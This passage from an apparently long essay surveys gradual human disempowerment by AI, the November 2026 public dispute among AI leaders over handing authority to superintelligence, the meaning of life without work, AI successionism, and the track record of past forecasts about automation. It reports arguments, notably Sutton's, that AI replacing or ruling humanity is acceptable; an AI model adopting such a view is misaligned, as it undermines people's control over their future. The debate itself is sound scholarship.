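### Would people notice and correct the drift?

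A common objection is that aligned AI, usually defined as AI that tries to do what its users want, would prevent all of this. People could ask it whether they were losing influence, which laws were responsible and what to do about it, then use its advice to organise while they still had votes and money. On this view, gradual disempowerment is a danger only if AI is misaligned or people fail to ask.

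Kulveit and colleagues don't think aligned AI is enough, because each system could do exactly what its owner asked while society as a whole moved in a direction few people wanted. Suppose two rival countries are each deciding whether people should review the decisions of military AI, which makes those decisions safer but slower. Both governments would rather both keep the review than both drop it. But each would gain an advantage by dropping it if the other kept it, and would be at a disadvantage by keeping it if the other dropped it, so both drop it. Honest advice from an AI would not change this, because both governments already understand their situation.

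They could escape by signing a treaty if each could check what the other was doing. AI might make this much easier by inspecting computer code or proposing terms that both would accept. Critics are therefore right that aligned AI would help. It would also remove one common cause of bad policy, the failure to foresee its consequences. The dispute is about how much of the problem comes from ignorance and how much from competition.

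Competition might also work more slowly than Kulveit and colleagues fear. People can benefit from a company without approving its every decision, so an AI could run it at full speed and send the profits to human shareholders. Suppose half of all capital belongs to companies like this, which pay out 2% of their value each year and grow by 8%. The other half belongs to AI-run companies that pay nothing to people and grow by 10%. After fifty years, the companies owned by people would be 47 times larger, but their share of all capital would have fallen from 50% to 29%. People would be much richer but somewhat less influential. Even this decline would require a government to let AI systems own themselves first, because companies today ultimately belong to people, governments or charities.

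Another criticism targets the assumption in *Gradual Disempowerment* that institutions serve people fairly well now. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* accepts the basic model but questions whether civilisation still organises itself around human flourishing, and asks how anyone would measure it. If the decline began long before AI, protecting present institutions from AI would not be enough to reverse it. Kulveit and colleagues say only that current systems satisfy people to some degree, which is easier to defend, but they admit that the loss of human influence will be hard to measure.

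*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for all assuming that AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose power. But developing AI requires stable power grids, trade in chips and investors who expect to be repaid. If the loss of human influence damaged the states and markets that provide these things, it could also slow the AI development that was causing it.

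In an October lecture at Harvard, later published as *The Silent Consensus* (2026), Dean Ball, who leads work on strategic futures at OpenAI, argued that events have gone better than pessimists would have predicted. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said that a pessimist told about today's AI five or ten years ago would probably have expected far more unemployment and a greater loss of human control. He admitted he could be wrong, especially if AI companies that run themselves begin to outcompete those run by people.

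Ball's observation is a good reason to distrust predictions of sudden change. It is much weaker evidence about the distant future, because today's AI still can't replace most employees, so we have not yet seen what employers and governments do when they no longer need people.

### The November 2026 dispute

Ball says there is a "silent consensus" in the AI industry that machines will inevitably take over the running of companies and governments. He says the people who believe this don't all want it to happen. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes one such person, an employee of a large AI company who expected a superintelligence to rule over people. He told Teslo that it wasn't the outcome he preferred, but he could see no other option and thought it better than everyone dying.

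The argument became public on November 25 in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026). People familiar with discussions inside Anthropic said that some employees had come to agree that humanity would hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. Supporters of this view argue that once self-driving cars are clearly safer than human drivers, people should drive much less. In the same way, it might be wrong to insist on human control if AI could prevent disasters or cure diseases better than any person.

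Mills linked this view to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February, Amodei had said that society would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, and that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their enemies used them first. But Mills also reported that Amodei expected many cases in which people would want to stay in charge, even if they made worse decisions.

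Leaders of rival companies took the opposite side, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. He also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). Elon Musk sounded more resigned. He repeated his long-held view that people would become like pet Labradors, although he also supports brain implants to help them keep up.

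Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and compared rule by AI with autocracy, which would not be justified even if it were more efficient. He called letting AI govern "a terrible idea" (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*). He has mixed views on the separate question of whether AI should drive a car, design a cancer drug or write software from start to finish. He thinks such uses could save many lives, but that society may need to slow some of them so that people have time to adjust to losing their jobs. He would also consider limits on letting AI build the next generation of AI.

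He accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, agreed with him about the slogans. Axios, which published the original report, told Castro it stood by its reporting.

Five days later, Altman, his colleague Greg Brockman and OpenAI made a more specific proposal. Their *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, quotes Altman as saying that the limits could rise as safety measures improved and people became more capable.

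Altman, Wang and Amodei all publicly oppose letting AI govern. All three also lead organisations that are building systems to do more of people's work, and they have commercial reasons to reassure the public. Their statements show which position they think they can defend, but are poor evidence of what their companies will do under pressure from competitors.

Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task is reasonable, but it could be hard to maintain. A housing minister might ask AI to draft a law, estimate its cost, answer objections and choose which landlords to inspect. She could approve each of these tasks, but if she couldn't follow the reasoning or suggest an alternative, the AI would be making most of the policy. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro also quotes, fears that within five to twenty years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science.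 They could reach that point without anyone deciding to hand over control.

OpenAI's proposal deals with this more directly, because people would find it easier to supervise an AI whose abilities were not too far beyond their own. But the limits would have to apply to every leading developer, because a company that held back alone would lose customers to its competitors, and a government that did so might worry about its enemies. Someone would also have to measure an AI's abilities against people's and decide when it was safe to raise the limit.

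## Can people matter without being needed?

People who lost both their work and their influence might still matter. Restrepo raises the issue at the end of *We Won't be Missed*, arguing that work has given people recognition as well as an income, because they knew their efforts made society better off and others would miss them. He thinks AGI would break this connection, because human skill would no longer make an appreciable difference to living standards.

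His worry touches on three claims that people often run together:

- People's lives have value: they matter morally.
- Their activities have meaning: what they do is worth doing, and they have reason to care about it.
- Their contribution makes a difference: other people would be worse off without it.

Restrepo's remark directly threatens only the claim about contribution. A life can have value without being useful, as a newborn's does. A woman who learns the cello for her own enjoyment may find it deeply meaningful, though nobody else would lose anything if she stopped.

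Even the threat to people's contribution is smaller than it sounds, because workers in Restrepo's model still add to output as their share of it shrinks. If labour's share of income had fallen to 1% and half of all workers stopped working, output would drop by about 0.5%. An economy growing at 8.5% a year would make up that loss in about three weeks.

Nearly all individual workers are already in this position. When one accountant retires, national income barely changes, but her clients and colleagues may miss her a great deal. Restrepo expects that hospitality and live performance could still offer people meaningful work. His remark is therefore most troubling for people such as medical researchers, whose sense of purpose depends on improving life for everyone.

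It would be more troubling still if an activity had to help others to be meaningful. John Danaher assumes something close to this in *Virtual Reality and the Meaning of Life*. He says a meaningful life has to satisfy the person living it and also make some positive difference to the world, by doing good, adding to knowledge or creating something beautiful. He treats meaning as a matter of degree, so the lives of people who contributed less could still have some.

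### Would losing discovery be an irreparable loss?

In *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, the philosopher Harvey Lederman considers what would happen if machines made every new discovery, starting with an argument for pessimism. Only one expedition could be the first to reach the South Pole, and Robert Falcon Scott was devastated when he arrived a month after Roald Amundsen. Likewise, nobody can be the first to prove a theorem that a machine has already proved. If making discoveries is valuable in itself, people would lose something irreplaceable.

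Lederman wanted to believe this argument but came to reject it. Alexander Fleming's discovery of penicillin saved a vast number of lives. If we learned that an alien had discovered it thousands of years earlier, we wouldn't think that Fleming's life had gone worse. Lederman concludes that discoveries matter for what they bring about, such as a cure, an understanding of the world or the discoverer's joy.

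The best objection is that the alien takes away only Fleming's claim to be first. Fleming still worked the answer out for himself, whereas a scientist with a superhuman AI could ask for it. If Fleming had copied the recipe from the alien's notes, he would have saved just as many lives, but many people would think he had achieved less. So finding things out may have some value that depends neither on being first nor on the results. People could keep part of that value by refusing to look up the answer, as they do with crosswords, but they would be solving puzzles without adding to what anyone knows.

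Lederman's conclusion is also of limited comfort to researchers. If Fleming's work mattered because it relieved suffering, nobody else would have the chance to do the same once machines had cured every disease. Lederman accepts this and thinks it would be a real loss, because meeting other people's serious needs is good in itself. But he denies that life would be worse overall, since many jobs are unpleasant. He also considers it narcissistic to regret the end of disease because it deprives you of the chance to be a hero.

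He compares the loss to the decline of the dialects in his in-laws' valley in the Italian Alps, which have separate words for boiled and dried chestnuts. People there can reasonably mourn the dialects without wishing to go back fifty years, to a time when they could not be sure of a meal.

#### The Riemann hypothesis

Mathematicians are already facing a version of this loss. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The proof is about 17 million lines of computer code. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) reports that no human has read it through and quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

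Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had argued that summer that mathematicians should put less emphasis on being first and more on digesting proofs. Digesting a proof includes explaining the result and finding the right proof of it, which may not be the first. De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further, saying that a proof should give people insight. Their definition is a reasonable view of why people do mathematics, though the theorem is proved whether or not people gain insight from the proof.

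On this view, mathematicians still have plenty to do. An AI might explain the proof better than any professor, but readers would still have to understand it themselves. Lederman's deepest fear is that they won't be able to understand it. He now feels part of humanity's shared projects because he can roughly follow what the best researchers are doing. If machines whose work makes no sense to him replace those researchers, he will lose that feeling too.

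### Games, chosen difficulty and relationships

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom asks what people would live for in a "post-instrumental" world, where nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose. Hammerton (2024), in a review also titled *Deep Utopia*, explains that Bostrom separates two problems. Shallow redundancy means people no longer need jobs, and Bostrom thinks a culture that taught people to use leisure well could deal with it. Deep redundancy means people no longer need to make any effort, even for their own benefit. Tiny robots could exercise people's muscles while they slept, and an AI could edit their brains so that they understood the Riemann proof without studying it.

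Bostrom suggests that people could create what he calls artificial purpose by setting themselves difficult tasks or having AI design some for them. The Independent gives his example of Mount Everest. Nobody needs to climb it, but doing so gives climbers a purpose. Relationships are another source of purpose. A machine could knit your friend a better scarf, but knitting one yourself would express your feelings in a way the machine's scarf could not.

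Hammerton's main objection is that Bostrom never says how to weigh lost meaning against other goods. Bostrom suggests that intense pleasure and beauty might make up for having less meaning, but we can't tell whether they would without knowing how much each is worth. He also suggests that people could find meaning in loving and appreciating what is good, without producing any of it. The philosopher Thaddeus Metz disagrees, and Hammerton points out that Bostrom doesn't systematically defend his theory against rivals such as Metz's. The objection about weighing is fair, but it applies equally to pessimists, who have to explain why losing some meaning would outweigh the end of poverty and disease.

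Relationships may also be less secure than they look. Bostrom imagines that loving parents might hand their children over to a robot that taught them better and never lost its temper, and that insisting on doing the job themselves would then be selfish. Lederman is unsure, because small acts of care may be worth more from someone who loves you, even if a robot would do them better. If part of what a child needs is to be looked after by a particular parent, a more patient robot could not replace that parent.

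#### Danaher's virtual utopia

Danaher is more enthusiastic about the end of work. Lederman quotes his view that "Work is bad for most people most of the time." But on his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions (2016), Danaher accepts that automation also threatens other sources of meaning. His book *Automation and Utopia* defends a "retreat from reality" into virtual worlds, according to his flyer.

Games are central to this proposal. The philosopher Bernard Suits described them as "voluntary attempts to overcome unnecessary obstacles". Golfers, for example, could carry the ball to the hole but choose to hit it with a club. Danaher uses "virtual" broadly, to include invented worlds such as sport and theatre as well as computer simulations. A footballer spends much of life following arbitrary rules, and few people would call that life meaningless. Players can develop their skills, make real friends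 and help one another.

The strongest objection comes from Danaher's own requirement that a meaningful life make a positive difference to the world. A famous footballer gives pleasure to millions, but most players have no audience, and AI might put on a better show. Helping another player often meets a need that exists only because of the game. That leaves the players' own skills, characters and friendships. Danaher counts these as contributions, so on his view players can still lead meaningful lives. This will not satisfy someone who thinks a contribution has to benefit people outside the game.

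People also differ in what they can enjoy. Jason Polak, a reader of Lederman's essay, objected that most people can't find real meaning without goals that go beyond games. Lederman replied that academics may depend on their work more than most, and that he himself enjoys rock climbing without being very good at it. Another reader, who had been retired for more than four years, said he was happy with films, books and video games and did not look for meaning at all. But the Go champion Lee Sedol retired after losing to a Google program, because no human could be the best player any more.

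### Could AI be a worthy successor?

Some people accept a future in which AI replaces humanity altogether. Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, thinks that some form of succession is inevitable. In an interview with Patel, he gave four reasons:

- No government or organisation represents all of humanity, and people don't agree on how to run the world.
- Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
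- They will not stop at human-level intelligence.
- Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Sutton's "succession" includes people who use AI to enhance themselves, so it does not have to mean human extinction. Greater intelligence also may not lead to greater power, since clever people often work for less clever ones. Even if succession were inevitable, it could still be bad, as death is.

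Sutton has other reasons for welcoming it. He thinks we could choose to regard AIs as our offspring and take pride in what they achieve. In his view, humanity's record is poor, and he warns against feeling entitled to control the future because we were here first. In a 2023 talk described in Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he said it would be wrong to treat powerful AIs as slaves. He thinks people and AIs could live together despite having different goals, as people already do with each other. He also told Patel that any change should be voluntary.

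Patel accepted the four steps but did not find them reassuring. He said that the Nazis were human too, and that nobody should be comfortable handing power to a future generation of them. He wanted to give AI good values, such as honesty and a refusal to do harm, much as parents try to do with their children. Sutton asked whether there were any values everybody could agree on. The question is reasonable, but it also creates a problem for Sutton, because without some standard nobody could tell a worthy successor from a terrible one.

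A lot depends on how the replacement happens. If everyone freely decided not to have children and left the world to AI, nobody would have to die early or give up anything against their will. If AIs killed everyone who objected, they would do an enormous wrong, however admirable their civilisation was afterwards. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* reports that Sutton, asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, answered that there was nothing sacred about human DNA. But most people who object to extinction do so because they care about the people who would die, not to defend human DNA.

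Jan Kulveit argues against replacement in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*. Most people want their children to inherit the future, so replacement would probably require force or trickery. It might also be irreversible, and we still understand little about consciousness and value. He adds that people could become much wiser, and should do so before making such a decision. He accepts that some handover in the distant future might be desirable, but says this is no reason to welcome the kind we would get by default. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio said in Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) that Sutton and others who think like him were "playing dice with humanity's future", and that building self-interested AI able to overpower people should be a crime.

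Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, take a middle position. They think humanity has absolute intrinsic value and that we should preserve it. But if climate change or an incurable virus were about to wipe people out, they would have us build artificial successors to carry on some of that value. These successors would have to be at least conscious or rational, so a machine that reasons well but feels nothing could qualify. Many people would see no value in a universe with only such machines, since nothing that happened in it would be good or bad for anyone.

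### What no forecast could settle

Suppose a reliable survey from 2080 found that 90% of people without jobs said their lives were meaningful. Sam Altman would feel vindicated, because he expects the jobs of the future to satisfy the people who do them, even if those jobs look pointless to us. Danaher would be encouraged but would still want to know whether these people did anything of objective value. A follower of Metz might say that most of the 90% were mistaken. All three could accept the survey's findings and still disagree about what makes a life meaningful.

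The survey would also leave open whose standards to use. Lederman suspects that he is an "out of date" model, and that his grandchildren will live happily in a world he could not be proud of. Their happiness could show that they had adapted well, or that they had forgotten something worth keeping. We can't settle which by better predicting what they will think, because we would still have to decide how much weight to give their judgement against ours.

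The dispute over successors is partly about whether AIs would be conscious, which is a question of fact. Scientists have no agreed test for consciousness, though they may find one. But even if everyone knew that the AIs were conscious and happy, people would still disagree about whether a trillion of them could make up for the loss of humanity. Those who value happiness wherever it occurs might think so, but discoveries about the machines would give no reason to change their minds to those who think people are irreplaceable.

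## What became of earlier forecasts about machines and human work?

Forecasts about whether people will be needed and paid can turn out right or wrong, though no forecast can settle whether a life without work is meaningful. People have made such forecasts for about a century, and the target dates of several well-known ones have now passed. Scoring them still takes judgement, because forecasters often attach conditions, leave out dates or use ambiguous words.

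### Keynes and the fifteen-hour week

Early in the Great Depression, the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930) that the standard of living in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times as high a hundred years later. People would have so little work to do that they might share it out in three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week.

The prediction about living standards has come true with about four years to spare. British income per head has grown between four- and fivefold since 1930, and American income per head by more. Keynes didn't need to foresee any particular invention to get this right. Growth of 1.4% a year produces a fourfold rise in a century, and 2.1% produces an eightfold one. He already thought technical efficiency was improving by more than 1% a year.

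The fifteen-hour week that Keynes forecast has not arrived. Full-time employees in Britain still average more than 35 hours. He assumed no important wars and no important increase in population, but the Second World War began nine years later and the world's population has roughly quadrupled. Incomes still rose about as much as he expected, so the war and population growth don't do much to explain why people kept working long hours, though a generous judge could call the forecast void because its conditions were not met.

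Keynes's forecast of a fifteen-hour working week looks better when leisure is measured over a lifetime rather than a week. AIER, an American economics institute, calculates that British workers had about 65.5 hours of leisure a week around 1930, out of 112 waking hours. A fifteen-hour working week would have given them 97, an increase of 48%, which is about twice the actual increase. But Crafts (2021), in *The 15-Hour Week*, counted the hours that people in Britain could expect to spend on leisure and unpaid work at home over their lifetimes. These rose by 58% between 1931 and 2011, rather more than Keynes would have expected.

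The lifetime figure doesn't make Keynes's forecast correct. He expected people to share the remaining work so that everyone did a little, but most people work long weeks for decades and then stop. Much of the extra leisure comes from living longer after retirement, and Crafts points out that saving for those years is one reason people can't work only fifteen hours a week.

Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost* blames inequality, arguing that the well-off took most of the productivity gains after the 1980s, when working hours stopped falling. Another possible explanation comes from Keynes himself, who distinguished absolute needs, such as food, from the desire to be better off than other people, which he accepted might have no limit. He expected people to satisfy their absolute needs and then turn to other things, but he probably underestimated how much they would keep wanting.

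*Revisiting Keynes Predictions About Work and Leisure* (2024), by a group of psychologists, examines what we can learn about the nature of work from the failure of Keynes's predictions. Keynes thought everybody would need some work to be contented, but that three hours a day would be plenty.

Keynes was right about "technological unemployment", which worried his readers more. He used the term for job losses that occur when machines save labour faster than the economy finds new uses for it. He called this temporary, and in the 96 years since, it has never become permanent across a whole economy.

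### Churchill's fifty years

In *Fifty Years Hence* (1931), Winston Churchill claimed that people could predict future inventions "with some assurance" but could only guess how those inventions would change habits and attitudes. His own forecasts for 1981 are a good test of this claim.

He expected scientists to release nuclear energy, and by 1981 nuclear reactors were supplying electricity. But his main example was the fusion of hydrogen into helium, which nobody had made into a source of power. He also expected people to grow a chicken's breast or wing without the rest of the bird. No shop sold such meat in 1981, and Singapore became the first country to approve its sale in 2020. He described a device that would let people see and hear into any room with similar equipment. Few people had one by 1981, though video calls are now ordinary.

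Churchill was much less accurate about the effects of these inventions. He thought easy communication would make cities unnecessary and town and countryside indistinguishable. By 1981 a larger share of the world's people lived in cities than in 1931, and cities did not empty when video calls later became common.

Churchill's forecast about workers was stranger. He took the word "Robots" from a play recently staged in London and used it for living beings that people would grow under glass and condition to tend machines without other ambitions. He thought this might be possible within fifty years, though he expected the laws of Christian countries to prevent it. Nobody has made such beings. He foresaw a demand for cheap and obedient machine-minders, but factories met it with electronic controls instead of living creatures.

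### How the Delphi method works

Keynes and Churchill each gave one person's opinion. In the early 1960s, researchers at RAND, a Californian think tank that did much of its work for the US military, looked for a better way to use experts. Gordon (2016) recalls in *The Delphi Method* that they distrusted meetings, because the loudest person may win and people hate to abandon a position in front of colleagues. One early project combined the tips of horse-racing experts, because the researchers could check the results within a day.

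They developed the Delphi method, in which the experts are anonymous to one another and the researchers send everyone a summary of the group's answers, including the reasons for extreme ones, before asking again.

Gordon and Helmer used the method to look up to fifty years ahead in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964). They approached about 150 people, and 82 took part, including the writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke. Just over half were RAND staff or consultants, and only 21 were economists or social scientists. Six panels covered science, population, automation, space, war and weapons. Each panel answered four questionnaires about two months apart, with an average of 14.5 replies per questionnaire.

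The researchers turned these replies into a date in four steps:

1. Panel members listed developments that they thought might happen.
2. Each member divided 100% among several future periods, with "never" as one of the options.
3. The researchers found the year by which that member's probabilities added up to 50%.
4. They put everyone's years in order and took the middle one, the median.

Suppose a member gives a development a 20% chance of happening before 1972 and a 30% chance of happening between 1972 and 1980. The chances add up to 50% by 1980, so that member's year is 1980. If five members' years are 1972, 1974, 1975, 1988 and "never", the median is 1975. Unlike an average, a median can include an answer of "never".

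The panels also reported quartiles, the dates that enclose the middle half of the answers. These were far apart for distant events, averaging about 1988 and 2024 for events with a median date of 2000. In later rounds, members saw the group's range and could change their answers or defend unusual ones. The ranges typically shrank to about five-eighths of their original width, although agreement among experts doesn't show that they are right.

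#### The effect of wording

Gordon and Helmer changed one question substantially between rounds. They first asked the automation panel when computers would become the most significant intelligence on earth, and at least a quarter of the answers were "never". They then asked when a machine would comprehend standard IQ tests and score above 150, and the median answer was 1995, with quartiles of 1985 and 2025. After they explained that "comprehend" meant only being able to answer printed questions, the median moved to 1990 and the quartiles to 1984 and 2000.

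The panel came closer to agreement partly because the question had become narrower. Someone could expect a machine to pass an IQ test by 1990 and still think computers would never surpass people in general.

### What the automation panel got right and wrong

The automation panel made the four forecasts in the study that bear most directly on human work. The science panel also gave a date for the link between brains and computers.

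| Forecast | Median year | The situation by then | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation of offices and services displaces 25% of the work force | about 1975 | US employment had grown by about 16 million since 1964 | Wrong |
| A machine scores above 150 on IQ tests | 1990 | No machine could read and answer a general IQ test | More than 30 years early |
| A direct link between brain and computer extends a person's intelligence | 2010 (automation panel), 2020 (science panel) | Implants let a few disabled people operate computers | Wrong so far |
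| International agreements guarantee everyone an economic minimum | 2024 | A few countries had tried basic incomes | Wrong so far |

Whether the office forecast was right depends on what "displacement" means. If it means that a quarter of workers lose their jobs and find no others, that has not happened. If it means that machines take over a quarter of the jobs people did in 1964 and those people move to other work, the forecast looks better over a longer period, because typists, filing clerks and switchboard operators largely disappeared. On either meaning, 1975 was much too early, since the number of American clerical workers was still rising.

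RAND's own later review, *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (Bauman, 2020), was more favorable to the study. It lists robots' elimination of some jobs among the predictions that came true. Almost any forecast about automation would pass that test, but the panel's prediction was more specific, naming a quarter of the work force and a date.

The best AI models can now answer printed questions about text and diagrams, so they would very probably pass the IQ test in the panel's forecast. But passing no longer means what the panel may have thought it meant, and the forecast could come true without the consequences that made it interesting. A person with an IQ above 150 can usually learn to do an office job, whereas the leading models still fell short of Epoch AI's standard for an employee in November 2026.

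The forecast about brains and computers requires a device that extends intelligence. Existing implants mostly restore lost abilities, such as speech, so they don't count. The experts' estimates of when such a device would arrive varied widely, with quartiles of 1985 and 2600 on the automation panel and 1990 and "never" on the science panel. Guaranteed economic minima have not arrived either, but the quartiles for that forecast were 2018 and 2100, so many members' dates are still in the future.

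A forecast's median year is the year by which the panel gave the event roughly even odds of happening, so about half of a well-calibrated panel's forecasts should come true by their median years. None of these four did. If the forecasts were independent, a well-calibrated panel would miss all four one time in 16. But they all depended on rapid progress in automation, so the four misses are only modest evidence that the panel was too optimistic.

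#### The upheaval that a third of them expected

Almost everyone on the automation panel thought unemployment caused by machines was a serious problem. A third, probably about five people, expected social upheavals. Most thought suitable measures would prevent severe disruption.

The panel rated ten such measures. It preferred creating new kinds of jobs and retraining people, and gave its lowest marks to laws that would protect household and service jobs from automation. Gordon and Helmer were more worried than most of the panel. They thought an automated economy might need only the most able people, that earning a living might become a privilege, and that society might have to protect service jobs after all. Another RAND paper, *On the explosion of automation* (1964), also expected machines to remove many industrial jobs and called for retraining.

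The panel gave no date for the upheavals, so nobody can score that forecast strictly. Factory closures have badly damaged many towns since 1964, but automation has not caused a general breakdown in any rich country. The majority therefore looks right about the outcome, but less right about the reason. It thought governments were fairly likely to shorten the working week by 20%, which would have cut a 40-hour week to 32 hours, but they did not. New kinds of jobs appeared mainly because customers wanted new things.

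One participant wrote that there was no relation between the level of technology and the level of employment. So far, this view has predicted total employment better than the other experts' fears have.

### Three forecasts from the 2010s

More recent forecasts have the advantage of concerning machines that resemble today's.

#### The Pew canvass

In 2014 the Pew Research Center asked technology experts whether AI and robots would have displaced more jobs than they created by 2025. Of the 1,896 who answered, 48% said yes and 52% said no. The respondents were not a representative sample, so the narrow majority is weak evidence of what most experts expected.

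The optimists appear to have been right. US unemployment stayed between 4% and 5% throughout 2025, compared with about 6% in 2014, and many more people had jobs. These figures don't measure exactly what Pew asked about, because employment also grows with the population, and nobody can count every job that a technology creates or destroys. But if machines had displaced workers on the scale that many of the pessimists described, it would have been hard to miss.

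The optimists were less accurate than the result suggests. Many of them also expected machines to take over much of existing work by 2025, but thought people would invent enough new jobs to make up for it. Machines took over less than that, so the economy didn't have to replace as many jobs as they expected.

#### Frey and Osborne's 47%

In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation. They and a group of machine-learning researchers first labelled 70 occupations by hand as fully automatable or not. Frey and Osborne then trained a statistical model to predict those labels from nine features of each job, such as how much persuasion, originality or manual dexterity it required. They used the model to estimate the probability of being automatable for each of 702 occupations, and classed those above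 70% as high risk.

Frey and Osborne asked which jobs computers could do, perhaps within "a decade or two". The first decade ended in 2023 and the second will end in 2033. They said they were not estimating how many jobs machines would actually take, but many people took their work as a forecast that 47% of jobs would disappear. US payrolls grew from about 136 million in 2013 to nearly 160 million in 2025, which refutes the popular version but not the original claim.

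The model gave telemarketers a 99% chance of being automatable and accountants 94%. The number of American telemarketers has since fallen sharply, while the number of accountants has grown. Even if both probabilities were right, they would be of little use for predicting employment, because an accountant whose software does the calculations may take on more clients.

The result also depended heavily on treating each occupation as a single unit. In a 2016 study for the OECD, Melanie Arntz and colleagues looked at the tasks that individual workers do and put the share of highly automatable jobs at only 9%. Workers with the same job title often do different tasks, some much harder to automate than others.

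#### Hinton on radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, told a Toronto conference in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it was obvious that AI would outperform radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten, and both periods have now passed.

Hinton's advice was bad, because a medical graduate who followed it would have avoided a profession that was short of staff by the time they finished training. In 2025, American hospitals offered a record number of training places in radiology, and the New York Times reported that the Mayo Clinic employed 55% more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis.

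He did better on that narrower claim. Well before the ten years were up, AI programs had matched or beaten radiologists at particular tasks, such as finding signs of breast cancer in X-rays. But patients still needed radiologists, who also decide which scan to do, carry out procedures and discuss results with other doctors. Hospitals want somebody to take responsibility for the diagnosis, and older populations need more scans. In the hospital system that Goldsmith-Pinkham studied, each radiologist came to read nearly twice as many scans a month.

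### Did forecasters do better on technology than on its effects?

Churchill's claim that inventions are easier to predict than their social effects fits most of these cases. Keynes correctly predicted economic growth but not what people would do with it, and Hinton was partly right about image analysis but wrong about jobs.

RAND's forecasts about birth control and population offer the best comparison. The science panel expected oral contraceptives or another cheap and effective method by about 1970, and the pill did spread quickly. The population panel expected about 5.1 billion people in 2000, but there were about 6.1 billion. Gordon and Helmer had noted that the experts agreed much more about whether birth control would be available than about whether people would accept it.

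Gordon's own review of the 1964 study lists 13 successes, including organ transplants, artificial organs and automatic translation, and five failures, including fusion power, a human landing on Mars and the population forecast. He calls the review cursory, and it includes no forecasts about employment. Some of the successes were easy to predict, such as the pill, which American doctors could already prescribe in 1960. Others arrived very late. Gordon and Helmer expected automatic translating machines by 1984, but machine translation good enough for everyday use came in the 2010s.

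Other technology forecasts from the period were also too optimistic. In *Should we trust the oracle?*, Kreling went back to the contributors to a 1969 Delphi study and found that many had become thoroughly disillusioned with it. Coefficient Giving, a grant-making organisation, reports that only about 45% of 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener forecast for 2000 had arrived. Technical forecasters have therefore been better at predicting what people would invent than when they would invent it.

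Technical forecasts also require less to come true. A single demonstration can show that a machine translates a sentence or that a surgeon can transplant a heart, but a forecast about jobs comes true only if millions of employers, customers and workers change what they do. It would be fairer to compare "a quarter of offices use computers" with "a quarter of office workers lose their jobs", because both require wide adoption.

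Forecasts about society can also change what happens. If experts warn of mass unemployment, a government may retrain workers and so prevent it. Gordon and Helmer considered whether this made honest forecasting impossible, and showed that it did not. Let f(x) be the probability of an event after forecasters announce a probability of x. They need to find a value for which

f(x) = x

Suppose the chance of an upheaval is 50% if nobody issues a warning, and each percentage point in the announced probability prompts enough preparation to lower the real chance by a quarter of a point. If the announced probability is x, the real chance is f(x) = 0.5 − 0.25x, and the only forecast that remains correct once announced is 40%. A forecast of 50% would be too high, because announcing it would lower the real chance to 37.5%. In practice nobody knows how strongly a government will respond, which makes social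 forecasts harder to produce and score.

### Why these cases settle so little

Famous forecasts are a poor sample of all forecasts. People remember Keynes's forecast because he was famous, and Churchill's forecast about chicken because it was funny and later came true. They have forgotten thousands of dull predictions, some of which were probably accurate. It is easy to find examples that make forecasters look foolish or wise, but a handful of well-known cases can't establish a base rate, the frequency with which such forecasts come true.

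Churchill made this mistake himself when he praised Tennyson's poem "Locksley Hall" as the most wonderful of modern prophecies. The poem had described air travel, war in the air and a "Parliament of man" that would end war, but Churchill picked it with hindsight. He also judged too soon that the League of Nations had fulfilled the last prediction. The Second World War began eight years later.

The record also contains no test of a world with AGI. Some predictions of mass unemployment failed because the machines arrived late, as with RAND's office automation. These failures are evidence about the pace of invention, but not about what employers would do once the machines existed. Other predictions failed because machines took over part of a job and left the rest to people, as in radiology. They are good evidence that partial automation can leave plenty of work, but a machine that could do everything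 a radiologist does would leave no tasks that only a person could do.

The evidence about horses was also reassuring for decades. Railways took over long journeys in the nineteenth century, but the number of American horses kept growing into the 1910s, partly because horses carried passengers and goods to and from the stations. In 1900, decades of data would have supported the conclusion that new machines always made more work for horses. That pattern ended because motor vehicles could do the short journeys as well.

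## How accurate are forecasts that look ten years or more ahead?

Several researchers have scored hundreds of long-range forecasts instead of relying on a few famous ones. None of these forecasts covered what people would do after AGI, but the results still bear on how much to trust a fifty-year forecast that people will be needed, paid or in power.

### The Brier score

When a forecaster states a probability, the usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score:

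(f − x)²

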